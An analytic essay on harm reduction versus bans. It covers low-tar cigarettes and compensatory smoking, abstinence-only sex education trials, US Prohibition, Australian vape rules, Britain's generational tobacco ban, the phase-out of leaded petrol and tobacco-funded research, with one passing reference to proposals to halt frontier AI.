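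Cigarette companies knew about compensation early. As Cummings and colleagues report, Philip Morris's research director noted in 1961 that smokers who switched to high-filtration brands often smoked more to get the same delivery. A 1975 company study found that Marlboro Lights smokers took in as much smoke as smokers of regular Marlboros. Some engineers later designed cigarettes with compensation in mind. The industry called a cigarette "elastic" if it produced a low machine reading but gave a person a higher dose, and a 1984 British American Tobacco document recommended developing such designs "irrespective of the ethics involved".

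Rival manufacturers complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Barclay, a brand rated at 1 mg of tar. Its filter had plastic channels that a smoker's lips could easily block or crush. The courts ruled in 1985 that the official test could not properly rate this type of filter.

In *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024) used a machine to smoke 24 cigarettes sold in Australia under two sets of conditions. With the industry's preferred settings, cigarettes with more ventilation produced less tar. With 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds and the ventilation holes fully blocked, yields were far higher and ventilation no longer predicted them. Most smokers don't block every hole, but these yields are closer to what they inhale than the old ratings were.

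### Why health officials recommended lower tar

The advice to smoke lower-tar cigarettes was reasonable when officials first gave it. By the 1960s researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin, and they knew that people who smoked more got more lung cancer, so less tar should have meant less cancer. Officials also wanted something to offer the many smokers who could not or would not quit.

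Early studies of smokers also suggested that filters lowered risk. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* (1970) reported that people who had used filter cigarettes for more than ten years had to smoke more cigarettes to develop lung cancer than smokers of regular cigarettes did. It said that smokers at the time could be expected to have a lower risk than those of 1950, "unless they smoke more cigarettes", but that proof about any new product had to come from human beings.

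Officials underestimated how actively smokers would try to maintain their nicotine intake, and how well engineers could design a cigarette to score low on a known test. They also went beyond the evidence by assuming that further cuts in measured tar would keep lowering the risk, when the early studies had mostly compared unfiltered cigarettes with the first filtered ones.

Many smokers took the advice. The US Public Health Service (1981) estimated that 18 million people, a third of American smokers, were using brands rated below 15 mg of tar, and that most had switched in the hope of reducing the danger. But *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes* (1984) cited several studies in which smokers compensated almost completely for lowered nicotine. It also noted that since the switch to filters in Britain, lung cancer deaths had fallen among younger men but not overall, and the rate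 among women was still rising.

Official advice changed only in 2001, when Monograph 13 found no good evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. By then, CancerNetwork reported, 87% of cigarettes sold in the United States were advertised as low in tar. "For decades, we told smokers, if you can't quit, switch," said Matthew Myers, who led an American anti-smoking campaign.

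### What happened to lung cancer risk

*Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) is the most useful single study. It used an American Cancer Society survey begun in 1982 and followed about 940,000 adults aged 30 or over for six years. About 225,000 were smokers at the start. The researchers grouped the smokers into four bands by the tar rating of their brand and counted deaths from lung cancer. There were 4,028 such deaths among all participants.

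The results are hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in one group with the rate in another after adjusting for differences such as age, education and diet. The comparison group is smokers of medium-tar filtered cigarettes, so a ratio of 1.44 means a death rate 44% higher than theirs. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Group | Men | Women |
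|---|---|---|
| High tar, unfiltered (22 mg or more) | 1.44 (1.20–1.73) | 1.64 (1.26–2.15) |
| Medium tar, filtered (15–21 mg) | 1 | 1 |
| Low tar (8–14 mg) | 1.02 (0.90–1.16) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| Very low tar (7 mg or less) | 1.17 (0.95–1.45) | 0.98 (0.80–1.21) |
| Quit at 55 or later | 0.63 (0.55–0.71) | 0.47 (0.38–0.59) |
| Quit at 35–54 | 0.23 (0.20–0.27) | 0.26 (0.21–0.32) |
| Quit before 35 | 0.06 (0.04–0.09) | 0.09 (0.05–0.14) |

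The ratios for former smokers are also adjusted for how much they smoked and the age they started, but this adjustment made little difference.

Unfiltered high-tar cigarettes were clearly riskier than the rest, but the risk stopped falling at medium tar. If it had followed the official tar figures, smokers of very low-tar brands would have had less than half the risk of medium-tar smokers. The data rule out a difference that large, but not a reduction of 5 or 10%. Quitting in middle age cut the risk by about three-quarters.

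Harris and colleagues recorded each person's brand only once, and smokers of very low-tar cigarettes had used their brand for just four to five years on average. Most participants were too old to have smoked low-tar cigarettes all their lives, so the study cannot show what happens to someone who starts on them as a teenager. Harris and Thun had both testified against tobacco companies in court.

Still, the result held among people who had smoked the same brand for at least ten years. It also held when the researchers excluded people who were already ill, since symptoms might have led them to switch to a weaker cigarette. Low-tar smokers were more likely to quit in later years, which should have made their cigarettes look safer than they were.

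It is less certain that the lack of a filter explains the higher risk of unfiltered cigarettes. People who stick with them may differ from other smokers in ways the study did not measure. Cummings and colleagues found another possible reason in old Philip Morris reports on nine popular brands, which show that filtered cigarettes contained less tobacco. In 1980, shortly before Harris's study began, the three unfiltered brands contained about 13% more tobacco on average than the six filtered ones. If risk rises in proportion to the tobacco burned, that difference would account for only part of a gap of 44% or 64%, and the filter may well explain some of the rest.

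Filters may also have changed which lung cancers people get. In the United States, adenocarcinoma, which tends to grow in the outer parts of the lung, was much rarer than squamous cell cancer in 1950 but more common by the 1990s. Everaert, Schoeters and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting public health and the environment*, blame ventilated filters, arguing that smokers draw the diluted smoke deeper and that the cooler burn produces more of certain carcinogens. In a 2014 report, the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had caused the rise in adenocarcinoma, but called the evidence against ventilation in particular only suggestive.

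### The case that lower tar did help

Some researchers still find a benefit. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* (Lee, Forey and Coombs, 2012) gathered 287 studies published before 2000 and found that lung cancer risk rose with tar level. Smokers in the highest tar groups had 1.42 times the risk of those in the lowest. Peter Lee, whose statistics firm produced the review, has long consulted for tobacco companies, which is a reason to look closely at the method but does not make the number wrong.

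The number is compatible with Harris's findings. Comparing only the top and bottom groups shows that their risks differ, but not where in the tar range the difference arises. In Harris's data, women who smoked unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had about 1.7 times the risk of women who smoked very low-tar brands, but all of that difference was between the high-tar and medium-tar groups. A smoker who read only the top-to-bottom comparison would wrongly conclude that switching from a medium-tar to a very low-tar brand lowered risk.

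Australian death records are harder to dismiss. Blizzard and Dwyer (2001), in *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking*, found that women born in the 1950s and 1960s were more likely to have smoked than those born in the 1940s, started younger and had smoked for longer by the age of 30. Yet their death rate from lung cancer at a given age was lower. Blizzard and Dwyer suggest that falling tar yields may be responsible. A public research council and cancer charities funded their work.

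The evidence concerns whole generations, so it cannot show that the women who smoked lower-tar cigarettes were the ones who avoided cancer. The later generations were still young when the study ended, and their deaths may only have been postponed. The estimate for women born in the late 1960s is based on two deaths.

Even if the decline is real, it need not conflict with Harris. When a consumer group tested the leading Australian filter brand of the early 1960s, it found 46 mg of tar, far above Harris's medium band. Ventilated filters did not arrive in Australia until 1975. Much of the fall in tar that these women experienced may therefore have been at the high end, where Harris also found a difference, and at first it came from changes other than ventilation. The Australian figures are compatible with a benefit from lowering very high tar, and perhaps with one for people who have never smoked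 higher-tar cigarettes.

American trends are less encouraging. Monograph 13 describes two large American Cancer Society studies begun more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower tar ratings, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked.

### Did "light" brands keep people smoking?

Monograph 13 argues that manufacturers aimed low-tar brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting, to keep them as customers. Spending figures only partly support this. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7* (1996), low-tar brands for many years took a larger share of advertising money than of sales. Companies were clearly trying to expand the low-tar market, but the figures do not show whether the new customers would otherwise have quit or smoked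 something stronger.

Many smokers believed the message. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* (Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2009), a survey of smokers in New Zealand, found that 42% of those on light brands thought them less harmful, against 26% of other smokers. A quarter of light-brand smokers thought such cigarettes made quitting easier, but they were no more likely than other smokers to have tried to quit. The belief has lasted. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke*, an American study from 2018, reported that 43% of smokers interviewed by telephone said they had at some point changed brand or style to reduce the risk to their health.

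The main evidence that switching prevents quitting comes from a US government survey in 2003. Tindle, Shiffman and colleagues (2009), in *Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement*, looked at more than 31,000 people who had been smoking a year earlier. Of these, 39% had at some time switched to a lighter cigarette. In the study's final analysis, 51% of the switchers had tried to quit during the year, compared with 41% of the others. But the switchers succeeded less often, and 4.3% of all switchers had quit, compared with 7.0% of people who had never switched.

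Smokers who switch to light cigarettes may be the ones who find quitting hardest, as *Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) noted, so switching itself may not have reduced their chance of quitting. The survey's design makes this explanation more likely. It included only people who were still smoking in 2002, so anyone who had switched to a light brand and quit before then was left out of the comparison.

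The reasons people gave for switching also count against the marketing explanation. Tindle and colleagues found no effect among people whose only reason was to reduce harm, although the effect should have been strongest in this group if false reassurance about health kept people smoking. The odds of quitting were 54% lower among those who had switched for the flavour, and 71% lower among those who had switched in order to quit. Smokers in this last group had already tried to stop by switching and were still smoking, which shows that they found it difficult.

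Other studies found different results. One followed smokers who moved to a lower tar category between 1989 and 1991, and found that they were neither more nor less likely to quit afterwards. Harris and his colleagues checked on about 30,000 of their smokers in 1992, and those who had smoked low or very low-tar brands ten years earlier were more likely to have quit. This does not show that the cigarettes helped them quit, because low-tar smokers in the study were also better educated and took more vitamins, and may have been more likely to quit anyway.

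These studies do not establish that light brands reduced quitting overall, although the brands probably kept some smokers from quitting. Even a small effect would matter. If 100 men switched to a light brand in middle age and five of them would otherwise have quit, the group's combined risk of lung cancer would be 4% higher as a result, using Harris's ratio of 0.23 for men who quit at that age. A cigarette that was 4% safer would cancel the loss. Harris's study was too imprecise to detect a benefit that small, and the surveys cannot show whether five, fifteen or none of the 100 would have quit. But the smokers were promised a much larger reduction in risk than 4%, and they gave up whatever chance they had of the much larger gain from quitting.

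### The ruling on "light" labels, and what replaced them

In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the major American cigarette companies had broken racketeering law through decades of fraud. She found that they had falsely promoted light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful in order to keep people smoking, and ordered them to stop using such terms. She did not need to settle how many people would otherwise have quit to reach that finding. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. That year Congress passed a law that banned "light", "mild" and "low" from American packs from 2010, unless regulators approve the claim.

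The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires member countries to prevent misleading packaging and lists "light" and "low tar" as terms that may create a false impression. At least 33 countries had banned such descriptions by 2009, according to Wilson and colleagues.

In Britain, an information campaign and the removal of terms such as "light" and "mild" from packs only partly corrected smokers' views. Australian companies gave up these terms in 2006 under a legal settlement, but switched to names such as "smooth" and "fine" and kept the pack colours that smokers already associated with strength. After the government imposed plain packs in 2012, companies put the colours in the product names. Winnall and colleagues found in 2023 that cigarettes called "gold" still had more ventilation than those called "red". An Australian law passed that year bans the colour names too. However,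 rules about names cannot stop the smoke itself from feeling milder.

In April 2023 Belgium's Superior Health Council, which advises the government, proposed that Belgium and the European Union ban cigarette filters. Everaert and colleagues, several of whom work for or with the council, argue that filters falsely reassure smokers, make smoking more pleasant and create litter, with some 4.5 trillion butts discarded worldwide each year. Philip Morris's Belgian branch called the plan "unrealistic, ineffective and counterproductive".

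The environmental argument for banning filters is strong, but the health benefit is uncertain. In a Dutch survey, 12% of smokers said a ban would be a direct reason to quit or smoke less, and 16% said they would smoke unfiltered cigarettes. If all of the 12% quit for good in middle age and the 16% took on the extra risk in Harris's table, total lung cancer risk would fall by about 2% among men and rise by about 1% among women. Another 27% had not decided what they would do, which is more than enough people to make the overall effect either a benefit or a harm. A ban looks better if something other than the missing filter explains why unfiltered cigarettes are worse.

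Banning the ventilation holes and keeping the filter would avoid that risk. Each puff would contain more smoke and taste harsher, so smokers would have less reason to think their cigarette was mild. European law, though, has encouraged the holes by capping the tar a cigarette may produce on a smoking machine. Philip Morris met the limit for Marlboro mainly by adding ventilation. A Dutch court confirmed in 2022 that the standard machine test understates what smokers inhale. Unless regulators also replace that test, a cigarette without holes could exceed the legal limit while giving its smoker no more tar than the ventilated one it replaced.

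## What have abstinence-only teaching and outright bans achieved?

Abstinence-only classes funded by the US government did not delay sex in a large randomised trial, though an abstinence course with a different design did delay it for some younger pupils. Bans have had mixed results. Prohibition cut American drinking sharply at first, but much of the effect later faded. Rules against leaded petrol ended one of the main sources of lead in people's blood.

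Abstinence-only teaching and bans work differently, though people often group them together because both reject the idea of making a risky activity safer. A teacher who tells teenagers to wait tries to change what they want but leaves the decision to them, whereas a legislator who bans a product tries to stop its supply, whatever buyers want. Evidence against one approach is therefore not evidence against the other, which matters for any proposed halt to frontier AI.

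### Abstinence until marriage

In 1996 Congress set aside $50 million a year for abstinence education, and states had to add $37.5 million. Under the law, each programme's "exclusive purpose" had to be teaching the benefits of abstinence, and it had to teach that sex outside marriage was likely to cause psychological and physical harm.

Congress later authorised a trial, which Christopher Trenholm and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica completed in 2007. The US health department's evaluation office, ASPE, published the results as *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*. The trial covered programmes in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi. All four offered more than 50 hours of teaching, and two met every school day. The researchers randomly assigned young people to a group that could attend or a control group that could not, and surveyed 2,057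 of them 42 to 78 months after enrolment, when they were on average about 16 and a half.

| At the final survey | Offered the programme (1,209) | Control group (848) |
|---|---|---|
| No sex in the past 12 months | 56% | 55% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had sex | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Had sex in the past year, always with a condom | 23% | 23% |
| Had sex in the past year, sometimes or always without one | 21% | 21% |
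| Believed condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed condoms never prevent herpes and HPV | 23% | 15% |

With groups of this size, the margin of error on the first row is roughly four or five percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on abstinence but not a small one. The Miami programme had the best result, with 48% abstinent in the past year against 43% of its control group, but it included only 480 girls across both groups, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

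Critics had predicted that the classes would lead to more unprotected sex, and the trial found no sign of it. But Milwaukee's schools also taught contraception from the fifth grade, and Miami's taught pupils about sexually transmitted diseases, so in those cities the trial measured the effect of adding an abstinence class to the usual lessons. It is weaker evidence about places where pupils are taught only abstinence, because the doubts the classes add about condoms could do more damage there.

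### Abstinence until ready

In 2010 John Jemmott of the University of Pennsylvania and two colleagues published a trial with a different result. They recruited 662 pupils aged 10 to 15 from four schools in low-income African American communities. According to *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors*, a summary by the National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the work, the researchers randomly assigned the pupils to five courses. One taught abstinence, one taught safer sex, two combined both subjects in either eight or twelve hours, and a control course covered general health.

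The abstinence course took eight hours over two Saturdays. Among pupils who had not had sex before the trial, 34% of those who took the course had sex within two years, compared with 49% of the control group, according to the US education department's *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention"* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2010). The course delayed sex for about one pupil in seven. The reviewers considered the trial well run but warned that the researchers had tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result.

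The samples were also small. *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* reports that 64 of 95 pupils in the abstinence group had not had sex after two years, against 47 of 88 in the control group. If the course did nothing, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. In the eight-hour combined course, 57 of 97 had not had sex, a proportion not significantly different from the abstinence group's.

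The trial is therefore some evidence for encouraging young teenagers to wait, but not for withholding advice about condoms, because pupils who received both messages did about as well. The combined courses also had an advantage of their own, since about 9% of their pupils reported having several partners, compared with 14% of the control group. None of the courses changed how consistently pupils used condoms.

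Jemmott's course also differed from the federal programmes in what it taught. It encouraged pupils to wait to have sex until they were ready for the consequences, whether or not they were married, and did not present sex as bad. Instructors were told not to disparage condoms and to correct false beliefs about them. For this reason the Guttmacher Institute, which researches sexual health, argues in its *Review of New Study on a Theory-Based Abstinence Program* that the trial does not weaken the evidence against abstinence-until-marriage teaching.

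The timing of the follow-up may matter as much as the content of the course. Jemmott's pupils were about 12 at the start and 14 at the end, whereas the Mathematica researchers measured outcomes when most of theirs were well into their teens. A course that persuades a 13-year-old to wait a year could look effective in Jemmott's trial and show little effect in Mathematica's. No trial has separated the effect of timing from that of content.

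### How strong is the evidence for the alternative?

Comprehensive sex education, which covers contraception and usually abstinence too, is the harm-reduction alternative. In 2023 a team from Dartmouth College reviewed 29 randomised American trials, nine of which tested teaching that emphasised abstinence. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news site, only one trial directly compared abstinence-only teaching with a comprehensive course, and it found no difference in how often pupils used condoms. Three trials of comprehensive courses found moderately fewer pregnancies, but the result was not statistically significant. Three trials that tracked sexually transmitted infections found no difference.

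Other assessments of comprehensive sex education are more favourable. *Sex Education Programs*, by the American health-policy organisation KFF, describes considerable evidence that comprehensive courses can delay sex and increase contraceptive use. A 2012 review led by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded from 66 studies that comprehensive programmes reduced pregnancies and infections, while 23 studies of abstinence programmes gave inconsistent results. Many of the reviewed studies were not randomised. Much of the evidence also comes from teenagers' reports of their own behaviour, which are a proxy for pregnancy and disease and are less reliable than the blood tests available to needle exchanges.

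The firmest result in this literature is that small payments or free uniforms that kept girls in school reduced pregnancies. It comes from a 2016 review of trials with 55,000 students in Europe, Latin America and Africa, which also found no evidence that sex education in schools by itself reduced pregnancies or HIV.

American abstinence teaching continues under the name "sexual risk avoidance education". GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that contractors check the curricula for medical errors on the health department's behalf and have found some. It also found that most of the department's performance measures lack near-term goals, which makes it hard to tell whether the teaching is working.

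### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 until December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. Drinking remained legal under federal law, so Prohibition banned only the supply of a product that millions of people already used.

There are no official sales figures for bootleg alcohol, so economists have to estimate consumption during Prohibition from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption barely changed immediately after repeal. This suggests that by 1933 the law was no longer reducing drinking much, although the Depression had also left people with less money to spend on alcohol.

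Other estimates of the fall are smaller. Mark Thornton, writing in 1991 for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the economist Clark Warburton's finding that the quantity of alcohol Americans bought may have fallen by 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. Thornton adds that drinking was already declining before Prohibition and that Americans spent more on alcohol during it. If they spent more on a fifth less alcohol, its average price must have risen by over 25%, but prices in general also rose steeply over that period.

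It is harder to tell how much of the decline Prohibition caused. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He offered three possible reasons: drinkers cared little about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or smugglers avoided so many taxes and regulations that illegal alcohol did not cost much more. The data gave some support to the last explanation. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) estimated that constitutional Prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10–20%. They found that earlier state bans had made little difference.

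These results conflict less than they seem to. Drinking could have been a third lower in the late 1920s than before the First World War even if Prohibition caused only part of the fall, since wartime restrictions and a long temperance campaign came first. Cirrhosis deaths are also an imperfect measure of drinking. They can fall quickly because some heavy drinkers recover when they stop, but new heavy drinkers take years to develop the disease. Researchers who rely on cirrhosis may therefore miss much of the later rise in drinking.

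Prohibition may have achieved more than its reputation suggests. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that it changed drinking habits drastically and held down consumption per person long after repeal. Miron and Zwiebel's figures partly support this, because drinking took about a decade to return to its earlier level. A ban can have a lasting effect if young people grow up without the habit, even when older drinkers break the law.

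Even a 35% fall in drinking would not have lowered total harm if each drink became 54% more harmful on average. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes dealers selling adulterated and even poisonous alcohol, and courts jailing many people for breaking the law. The cirrhosis figures do not include these harms, and nobody has a reliable total for them. Prohibition probably reduced liver disease, but it is uncertain whether it reduced harm overall.

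### Australia's vape restrictions

Since July 2024, pharmacies have been the only shops in Australia that can legally sell vapes, which heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. The legal products are reusable, come in plain packaging and taste of mint, menthol or tobacco. Convenience stores and tobacconists cannot sell even nicotine-free vapes, although they can still sell cigarettes.

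The Australian government's *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) estimates that 95.7% of the country's vape market is illegal. Officials seized 7.5 million vaping products in one year, about 14 times the number of vapes that companies legally imported. The 95.7% estimate comes from a survey of 4,000 nicotine users in March 2025, eight months after the law changed, when sellers may still have been clearing old stock.

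An illegal share of 95.7% does not show that the policy failed to reduce vaping. Suppose 100 people vape before a ban, then 30 quit and 70 buy illegally. The illegal share is now 100%, but 30% fewer people vape. The Australian Department of Health's *Over 10 million vapes seized and fewer young people taking up vaping* reports that vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 18% in early 2023 to 15% in 2025. The fall is modest, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of it the restrictions caused.

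The black market shows that pharmacy vapes are a poor substitute for what users want. The commissioner says price does not seem to drive the illegal vape trade, because the products are so different. Buyers presumably choose most illegal vapes for their flavours and convenience. Some illegal vapes are also more dangerous than legal ones. Australian health authorities have linked overdoses to vapes containing nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids. The restrictions may therefore have made each use more harmful for people who buy illegally.

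In September 2026 a majority of an Australian Senate committee recommended wider legal sales of vapes, modelled on New Zealand's rules. *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), from the vaping news site Clearing the Air, reports that senators from the governing Labor party and the Greens dissented. The committee did not say which shops should be allowed to sell vapes or how they should check customers' ages.

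### Britain's generational tobacco ban, and how smoking fell without one

The UK has chosen a ban that starts with people who have never been allowed to buy cigarettes. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Its main ban, not yet in force as of early December 2026, will make it an offence from 1 January 2027 to sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers anywhere in the UK to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026). Adults who buy these products for someone in that group will also commit an offence, but the law does not make smoking itself a crime.

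The oldest people covered will turn 18 on the day the ban begins, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. This avoids much of the problem Prohibition had, because most of the people affected are not yet dependent on cigarettes. Adults will also keep a legal substitute, since shops can still sell vapes to anyone over 18 under rules announced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026).

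The main weakness is that older people will still be able to buy cigarettes and pass them on. *New year, new smokefree future*, published by the British charity ASH (not the American campaign group of the same name), cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050. That depends on how many young people get cigarettes from older friends or illegal sellers, and Britain has no experience yet against which to test the projection.

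Only 10.3% of adults in England now smoke, and governments achieved most of the decline without a ban. They raised taxes, restricted advertising and stopped smoking in workplaces and other enclosed public places. These measures are use reduction, and mostly neither harm reduction nor prohibition. The United States followed a similar path. In Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*, an economist notes that the share of American adults who smoke fell from 40% in the 1970s to 16% by the late 2010s, and argues that raising prices works better than a ban.

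A very high tax can also create a black market. In Australia, tax makes up about A$30.57 of the A$42.99 price of a typical pack of 20 cigarettes. The commissioner estimates that 50–60% of the tobacco sold there is illegal, although adults can buy it legally. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives more recent, higher figures in *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products*, based on traces of nicotine in wastewater. Shteyman reports in *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* that four in five cigarettes and vapes now come from illegal sellers; less than a decade earlier, the share was 12%. The bureau's figures are higher than the commissioner's partly because they include vapes, nearly all of which are illegal.

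### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows what a ban can do when few companies make a product and buyers have a good alternative. From the 1920s, oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop it from igniting at the wrong moment in the engine. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and people nearby breathed it in. Lead damages the brain, especially in children.

Ethyl, Du Pont, PPG and Nalco were the only American companies making the lead additive in the 1970s. Making it required a chemical plant and careful handling of a highly poisonous liquid, so nobody could do it in a garage. The companies sold it to refiners, who ran a few hundred refineries at most. Regulators could therefore control the lead in the country's petrol by dealing with a small number of large, identifiable companies.

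The substitute was unleaded petrol. Refiners could prevent knocking by processing the fuel further or adding other compounds, at a modest extra cost. Drivers did not want lead for its own sake, and most would not notice that it had gone. Carmakers also had a reason to support the change. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the catalytic converters that cleaned their exhaust.

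The US Environmental Protection Agency reduced the lead in petrol in stages. Refiners had to report how much they used, and inspectors could check by testing a sample. For part of the 1980s, a refiner that used less than its limit could sell the difference to another, which gave slower companies time to rebuild their plants. The limit for leaded petrol fell from 1.1 grams a gallon in early 1985 to 0.1 grams in January 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

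In US government health surveys, average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead used in petrol dropped by about half. From the late 1970s to around 1990, average blood lead fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Petrol does not account for the whole decline, because food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans. But blood lead responds within months to a change in exposure, and its fall closely followed the fall in petrol lead.

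The American ban was slow to come. Health experts had warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, half a century before regulators acted. Other countries took longer, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021.

### When bans work

Lead in petrol differed from alcohol and vapes in almost every way that could affect a ban.

| | Alcohol, US, 1920–33 | Vapes, Australia, since 2024 | Lead in petrol, US |
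|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Home producers, bootleggers and smugglers | Importers, small shops and online sellers | Four manufacturers, selling to refiners |
| Dependence | Strong for some drinkers | Strong for many users | None |
| Legal substitute | Few alcoholic drinks for most people | Pharmacy vapes in a few flavours | Unleaded petrol |
| Detection | Hard, especially in homes | Possible in shops, harder online and at the border | A fuel test and refinery records |

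The favourable conditions all occur together in one column, so comparing these cases cannot show which condition matters most. Events within the lead case are more informative. Leaded petrol stayed cheaper than unleaded for years, and in the early 1980s the owners of more than a tenth of the American cars that needed unleaded fuel filled them with leaded anyway. Some widened the filler opening, which carmakers had narrowed to keep out the larger leaded nozzle. These drivers were not dependent on lead and could buy a substitute at the same petrol station, but the police could not watch every pump. Rules for millions of users had partly failed, but control over a few suppliers succeeded, because the cheating did less harm once regulators cut the lead at the refinery.

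Small aircraft show why having a substitute matters. Many of their piston engines need fuel that resists knocking very strongly, and leaded aviation fuel has been much harder to replace than leaded petrol for cars. American regulators exempted aviation fuel from the 1996 ban, and pilots still use the leaded kind, although its few suppliers are easy to find.

Dependence makes a ban harder to enforce because users will pay more and take greater risks to keep buying. A ban can still reduce use, as Prohibition's early effect on drinking shows, but dependence gives illegal sellers a steady market while they build their supply lines. The recovery in drinking during the 1920s fits this pattern. A ban may therefore be much less effective in its fifth year than in its first.

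Having few suppliers also has a drawback, since each has a lot to lose and enough money to resist a ban. Innospec, the last major maker of tetraethyl lead for cars, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia to keep the country buying the additive.

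## When does a safer product protect the industry that sells it?

A safer product protects the industry that sells it when companies can use it to delay rules, regain respectability or keep customers who would otherwise quit. This can happen even if the product really is safer. E-cigarettes help some smokers stop smoking, but cigarette companies also use them to argue for lighter regulation and a say in health policy.

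Smokers found low-tar cigarettes reassuring because of a misleading measurement. Before most low-tar brands existed, tobacco companies had found that sound science could also be reassuring.

### The Frank Statement and the research council

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette companies and tobacco growers' groups ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, 1954), in more than 400 newspapers. The press had recently reported experiments on mice that linked smoking with cancer. The companies replied that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), would run the programme under a respected scientist, advised by others with no stake in the industry.

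*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the head of a public-relations firm, persuaded the tobacco company chiefs that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. By paying for research, a company could say that it wanted the truth as much as anyone and that nobody knew it yet. If it had simply denied the danger, it would have had to argue with scientists.

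The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for much good science, but little of it was about smoking. Clarence Cook Little, who led its scientific board, testified in 1960 that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke. It also didn't pay for studies comparing disease in smokers and non-smokers. Industry money went to subjects such as genetics, viruses and basic biochemistry, and by one count it contributed to at least ten Nobel prizes. In a 1989 survey, most of the scientists the council funded said they believed that smoking caused serious disease, but only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

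So the companies did not need dishonest scientists. Suppose a sponsor pays for 100 careful studies of inherited cancer risk and none of the risk from smoking. Every finding may be true, yet someone who reads all 100 studies will overestimate the effect of heredity and underestimate the effect of smoking.

The research also gave the companies time, because they could treat each open question as a reason to wait. Little wrote in 1957 that the industry would support research until direct experiments proved or disproved the charges. The decisive experiment would have required assigning people to smoke for decades, which would have been unethical. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy in a memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the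 public.

The tobacco industry gained respectability from the institutions that accepted its research grants. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) described these grants as a large and growing source of support for basic biomedical research, worth tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1994 an expert panel had recommended that the US government stop funding cancer centres that took them, and a few institutions had forbidden their researchers to accept them.

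The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer rose from 41% in January 1954 to 92% by 1999, and it is hard to say how much faster it would have risen without the campaign. A 1998 legal settlement with American states dissolved the council, and Judge Kessler's 2006 fraud ruling barred the companies from rebuilding it in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

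### Nicotine without smoke

Most of the harm from cigarettes comes from inhaling the smoke of burning tobacco, so companies now sell several products that supply nicotine without burning anything. These include e-cigarettes, or vapes, and heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco leaf enough to release a vapour. Snus is moist tobacco that users tuck under the lip, and nicotine pouches are used the same way but contain no tobacco.

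There is good reason to expect e-cigarettes to succeed where the low-tar cigarette failed. Someone who puffs harder on an e-cigarette takes in more nicotine and more of whatever else is in the vapour, but no tar, because there is no tobacco smoke.

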